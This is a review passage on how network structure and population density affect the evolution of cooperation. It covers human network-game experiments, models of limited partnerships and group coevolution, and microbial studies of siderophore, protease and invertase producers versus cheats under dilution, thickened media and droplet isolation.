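Choosing partners requires knowing who defects. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014), in *Know Thy Neighbor*, made people pay to learn what a potential partner had just done. Players started with four partners, and each round they could cut one link or ask for a new partner picked at random. A new link needed both players' consent. After 15 rounds the results were:

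| Price of the information | Share of potential partners that cooperators checked | Average number of partners | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 95% | about 6 | about 80% |
| About half the gain from a cooperating partner | under 80% | about 5 | 55% |
| Almost the whole gain | about 60% | under 4 | 35% |

Defectors hardly ever paid to check partners, since they lost nothing by being linked to another defector. As cooperators checked less often, defectors found new partners more easily, and the incentive to cooperate weakened. At the middle price, some groups ended up almost entirely cooperative and others mostly defecting. The sparsest networks had the least cooperation, so having few links did not protect cooperators who could not choose them well.

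Moving away from defectors was a poor substitute for cutting links. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports an experiment in which 20 people occupied random cells of an 8-by-8 grid and could step into an adjacent empty cell each round. Cooperation fell from about 40% to about 20%, much as in earlier experiments on fixed grids, while the average number of neighbours rose from 2.4 to about four. Cooperators moved away from defectors, but defectors moved towards cooperators, and nobody could refuse a new neighbour. A player who moved away from a defector could also lose cooperating neighbours. Players could see only their immediate surroundings when choosing where to move.

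### Choosing whom to help

In all these experiments, a player made one choice for all partners. *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (Wardil and Hauert, 2016) let players choose separately for each partner. About 30 people per session started with no links. In each of 60 rounds, a player could start or stop helping up to two people. Helping someone cost the helper 1 token per round and gave the recipient 2, until the helper stopped. Each link was an act of help that the recipient could not refuse.

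Dense networks formed whether or not players could see who was helping them. By the end, each player helped an average of 62% of the others when helpers were hidden and 69% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. Players who helped few people received help from few, and no participant managed to earn more by withdrawing help. The data do not show whether generosity attracted help or followed it.

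Direct repayment cannot fully explain this cooperation, since people cooperated about as much when they could not identify their helpers. The most consistent pattern was a dislike of unequal earnings. About 60% of new links went to people earning less than the helper, and between 59% and 67% of removed links had gone to people earning more. When people in these sessions could adjust each link separately, they sustained cooperation at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 with about 20 recipients each, far more recipients than the rule b/c > k allows.

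Players who are short of time or energy may be unable to help everyone. *Edge Games* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) models players who can work with only a limited number of neighbours, such as delivery drones with small batteries. Each link, rather than each player, chooses whether to cooperate. A cooperating link contributes 1 to a pot at each of its two ends. Each pot grows by a factor r, and the k links at that end share it equally. If more links cooperate at one end than the limit allows, that pot yields nothing.

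The conditions follow from the return on each link. A link's contributions return r/k from each end, or 2r/k for a total cost of 2, so cooperating is worthwhile if r > k. If one end is already over the limit, the return is only r/k, which exceeds the cost only if r > 2k. When r is between k and 2k, links therefore don't start cooperating if either end is full. In the example with eight neighbours and a limit of four, slightly fewer than half the links end up cooperating. When r is above 2k, some players take on more partners than they can handle.

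We learn little from this model about protecting cooperators from defectors, because cooperating is already worthwhile when r exceeds k. The model does show how a population could distribute a limited number of partnerships without central control.

### When the network falls apart

Relinking can also leave players with so few contacts that strategies stop spreading. In *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 players in 300 groups that played public goods games. Players that earned more could join more groups, while those that earned little had to leave groups, usually the least profitable ones. Groups that had long contained only defectors dissolved and re-formed with new members.

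When earnings had a moderate effect on membership and the pot grew threefold, about 40% of players kept cooperating, although they belonged to very few groups. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the collapse of the network, which cut cooperators off from defectors and stopped strategies from evolving. The rules let every player belong to at least one group, so the "isolated" players are probably in small groups that share few members. The dilemma is also mild in a group of three, because with a threefold pot each contributor gets back exactly what they put in.

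When the pot was multiplied by four, there was much more cooperation, players belonged to over 30 groups on average, and defectors were shut out of the dense core. At higher multipliers cooperators died out, because players earned enough to join groups so quickly that defectors reached cooperators everywhere.

When earnings affected membership more strongly, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Cooperators earned more and joined more groups, defectors exploited the extra contacts, and earnings and memberships collapsed. In the sparse network that remained, small clusters of cooperators recovered and expanded again, unless cooperators had died out during the collapse.

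## Does limiting contact protect cooperators among microbes?

Bacteria and yeasts fit the models more closely than people in network experiments, who often decide in ways the models do not assume. A cell inherits its strategy, which spreads only if the cells that carry it divide faster or survive longer than others. Researchers can also follow more than a thousand generations within a year.

Many microbes release substances that help the cells around them. When iron is scarce, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, secretes pyoverdine, a type of iron-binding molecule called a siderophore. Nearby cells can absorb the iron-bound pyoverdine whether or not they made any. Cells that make none, which microbiologists call cheats, get the iron without using resources to produce pyoverdine. In the evolutionary game, the cheats are defectors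 and the producers are cooperators.

The cooperation dilemma also arises when *Pseudomonas* infects live hosts. In *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections*, researchers injected waxmoth larvae with producers, cheats or both. Producers killed the larvae after 12 hours on average, two hours sooner than cheats did, and mixed infections took an intermediate time. Cheats grew faster in mixed infections than alone, while producers grew more slowly.

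In a stirred vessel, where all cells have access to the same resources, cheats can destroy the population. The experiment in *Putting theory to the test* used *Pseudomonas* that feed on protein by secreting a protease, an enzyme that breaks it down. Mutant cheats, which did not help produce the protease, could not grow alone but did better than producers in a mixture. After the researchers introduced these mutants, all four replicate populations shrank greatly and three collapsed completely.

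But cheats do not always have an advantage. Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, found that making pyoverdine lowers a cell's fitness only when the cell is short of carbon or nitrogen, which pyoverdine contains. Cheats spread to high frequency when carbon limited growth, but not when phosphorus did. In donation game terms, c was close to zero when phosphorus limited growth, so producers needed no protection.

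### Diluting the culture

The simplest way to reduce contact is to spread the cells more thinly. In *Density Dependence and Cooperation*, Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues predicted that high population density is bad for cells that share a secreted substance. They tested this with *Pseudomonas* strains that produce different amounts of siderophore. Cheats did best relative to producers at high density, where they were closer to other cells and exploited their siderophores more effectively.

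Comparisons between densities need to keep the share of cheats the same, because that share matters too. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) found in an earlier experiment, reported in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, that cheats in unstructured cultures do best when they are rare.

In *High local substrate availability stabilizes a cooperative trait*, Bachmann, Molenaar and colleagues (2011) started every culture with equal numbers of producers and cheats of *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium that dairies add to milk. Producers have a surface protease that cuts milk protein into peptides, small fragments that cells can absorb, and some of these drift away to other cells. Cheats lack the protease, and they have long been a problem for the dairy industry because they can make a fast-growing starter culture grow slowly.

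The researchers repeatedly transferred the mixtures to fresh milk for about 100 generations. Each transfer started at a fixed density, between 1,000 and 10 million cells per millilitre, with three replicates per density. At the lowest densities, the producers' relative fitness was about 1, so they held their share. Their fitness fell below 1 as density rose, and density accounted for 91% of the variation in fitness. Low density removed the cheats' advantage, but the experiment does not show that rare producers could invade a population of cheats.

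Bachmann and colleagues also measured how well fed the producers and cheats were, by giving cells a gene that makes them glow more when they are short of peptides. The two types glowed about equally when producers made up 90% or 50% of a mixture, but the cheats were hungrier when producers made up only 10%. So a producer gets first access to the peptides it makes, which matters when few other producers are nearby.

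Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, found the same effect of density in a yeast experiment that involved no secreted substance. They used a strain whose cells form clumps. Each day they let the cultures stand for seven minutes and transferred only what had sunk to the bottom. Clumps sink four to five times as fast as single cells but grow more slowly. The cheats are single cells that grow quickly and sink by sticking to the clumps.

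Zorrilla González and Travisano diluted some cultures to 75%, 50% or 25% of full density just before the cells settled. Because the cells had already grown, this changed how often cheats met clumps but not that day's growth. They ran five replicates per density, one of which they excluded because of contamination, for 15 days, or about 60 generations. Cheats declined at every density, but faster in the more dilute cultures. By the fitted trend, the ratio of cheats to clumps fell about ten times further at quarter density than at full density over the 15 days. The researchers' projections of how many cheats would remain in the long run extend curves fitted to only 15 days of data.

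### Thickening the medium

Adding agar to the liquid makes it more viscous, which slows both the cells and the substances they release. Cells then stay closer to their relatives, and producers do better against cheats. According to the review *Bacterial cooperation in the wild and in the clinic*, cheats no longer overwhelm siderophore producers in a thick enough medium. This may matter in cystic fibrosis, where the mucus in the lungs is also thick.

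Figueiredo, Wagner and Kümmerli (2021), in *Ecology drives the evolution of diverse social strategies in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, let *Pseudomonas* evolve for about 1,200 generations without adding any cheats. They combined three levels of thickness of the growth medium with three levels of iron to make nine environments, kept 24 populations in each and analysed 16 of them. At the end, they tested the descendants of 20 cells from each population.

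| | Low iron | Medium iron | High iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin medium | **less pyoverdine** | **more** | **more** |
| Medium thickness | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
| Thick medium | **more** | **more** | more, but not significantly |

Cheats became common only in the thin medium with little iron, where cells need pyoverdine most and can easily use what others release. In the thick medium, cells that made more pyoverdine than their ancestors spread instead, as expected if thickness protects producers. But such cells also spread in the thin medium when iron was added, so higher production did not require a thick medium.

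It is also unclear what these overproducers gained. Figueiredo and colleagues expected them to outgrow ordinary producers, but they generally grew less well, although the difference was negligible in thicker or more iron-rich media. Many had mutations in the genes for quorum sensing, a signalling system through which bacteria coordinate the release of other shared substances, so more cooperation in one trait sometimes came with less in another.

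Close, lasting contact between cells does not always protect producers. In *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms*, Popat, Crusz and colleagues found that *Pseudomonas* mutants that do not take part in quorum sensing also exploit the others in biofilms, where bacteria live packed together on a surface. The mutants made biofilms thinner and less dense, and they reduced population growth more in biofilms than among free-swimming cells.

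### What corresponds to the number of neighbours?

Microbes have no fixed network, so none of these experiments varied degree directly. Diluting a culture leaves fewer cells close enough to use a producer's output and reduces the background supply that cheats depend on. Thickening the medium slows diffusion and keeps relatives together. Either treatment changes several things at once, and the experiments cannot show how much each change contributes.

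The models also differ in what a cooperator pays. In the donation game, a player pays c for each neighbour. A cell pays once to make a substance, however many cells use it. *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* notes that earlier mathematical results on spatial cooperation mostly concern games between pairs, and it derives a condition for substances that spread from cell to cell. If little of the substance leaks away, selection favours production when approximately

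b/c > 1 + λ(κ − 1)/κ,

where λ measures how readily the substance diffuses away from its producer, and κ is the Simpson degree, which equals the number of neighbours if all of them count equally.

| | 2 neighbours | 6 neighbours | 12 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| λ = 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

More neighbours make production harder to sustain, as in the rule b/c > k, but the effect is small and soon levels off. Doubling the diffusion has a larger effect than doubling the number of neighbours from 6 to 12. When the substance spreads so widely that all cells share it equally, selection favours production only if cells cannot survive without it.

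Between these extremes, how well producers do depends heavily on how the cells are arranged. Baker's yeast breaks down sugar outside the cell with the enzyme invertase, and *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* estimates λ at about 3 for the resulting sugars, which is too high for the approximation above. The model predicts that producers do better in flat colonies than in three-dimensional ones, where each cell has more neighbours, and better in thick media than in thin ones.

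Slow diffusion can also help producers survive by letting each cell recapture more of what it makes, a benefit that has little to do with its neighbours. Players in Nowak and May's grid game gain similarly by playing themselves. According to the review of cooperation in the clinic, producing siderophores becomes less cooperative and more selfish as the medium thickens. If a cell recaptured everything, there would be no dilemma. The success of producers in thick media is therefore weaker evidence that clusters protect cooperators than it seems.

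### Competition among relatives

The drawback of keeping relatives together is that they compete with one another for space and food. Suppose a patch of producers could grow to 80 million cells and a patch of cheats to only 20 million. If cells from both patches mix and then settle new patches, 80% of the settlers are producers. If each patch can hold only 20 million cells and no cells leave, the producers' extra offspring displace other producers, and producers remain half of the total. Cooperation fails under birth-death updating for the same reason, since a helped neighbour's offspring may displace the helper.

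Experimenters can avoid this by isolating cells while they grow and mixing them afterwards. Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, did so using droplets of growth medium suspended in oil. The shared good was the food itself. Some *Lactococcus* cells grow fast but waste food, while others grow slowly and produce more cells from the same amount. In ordinary liquid culture the fast cells win, because others eat whatever an efficient cell saves.

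In a droplet founded by one cell, all the food goes to that cell's descendants. Barrick Lab's laboratory protocol *Using Emulsions to Select by Yield* describes the rest of the cycle: the cells grow until the food runs out, the experimenter breaks the droplets and pools the cells, and a sample founds the next set of droplets. Efficient cells contribute more to the pool, so their share rises each round. If an efficient founder leaves 150 descendants and a fast one 100, efficient cells go from 1% of the population to more than half in 12 rounds. In the experiment, repeated rounds favoured high-yield strains, and their mutations changed how they took up and fermented glucose.

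The method combines complete isolation during growth with competition across the whole population afterwards, so it cannot show whether isolation alone would be enough to protect cooperators. The two-patch example suggests it would not.

Kümmerli et al. (2010) tested the role of competition separately. In one treatment, they randomised the reproductive success of *Pseudomonas* producers and cheats so that cheats could not benefit from growing faster. Producers were favoured only in that treatment, although relatedness, the r in Hamilton's rule, was the same when competition was allowed. The pattern of competition can thus decide the outcome even if the pattern of helping does not change.

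### When isolation harms producers

Some cooperators cannot grow alone. *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* describes an experiment with two strains of *Lactococcus* that feed each other. One releases glucose, and the other makes a protease that releases peptides. A third strain, the cheat, uses both products and supplies neither. When cheats could not grow without the other two, the cooperating strains increased their share in droplets.

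When cheats could reach just a tenth of the full population density on their own, however, they outcompeted the cooperators. With few founding cells per droplet, most cooperators landed without their partner strain, while cheats could grow a little anywhere. More founders solved this problem, but too many would put a cheat in almost every droplet. If the three strains are equally common and cells land at random, a cooperator's chances are:

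| Average cells of each strain per droplet | Lands with its partner strain | Lands with its partner strain and no cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

The researchers also found that an intermediate number of founders restored the cooperators' advantage. This resembles the peak in cooperation in simulations of partly empty grids, where cooperators also need enough neighbours to support one another.

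Low density can also stop cooperation from working. Zorrilla González and Travisano note that the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* feeds in groups and builds spore-bearing structures, and that both fail below a critical cell density.

Baker's yeast has a similar difficulty when sucrose is scarce, because the sugars a single cell releases mostly drift away before it can absorb them. In *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity*, researchers let yeast evolve in these conditions. Of 12 successful clones, 11 formed clumps because their cells did not fully separate after dividing, and ten made more invertase, the enzyme that breaks down sucrose. A cell in a clump has more close neighbours than a free-floating one, but nearly all of them are its relatives.
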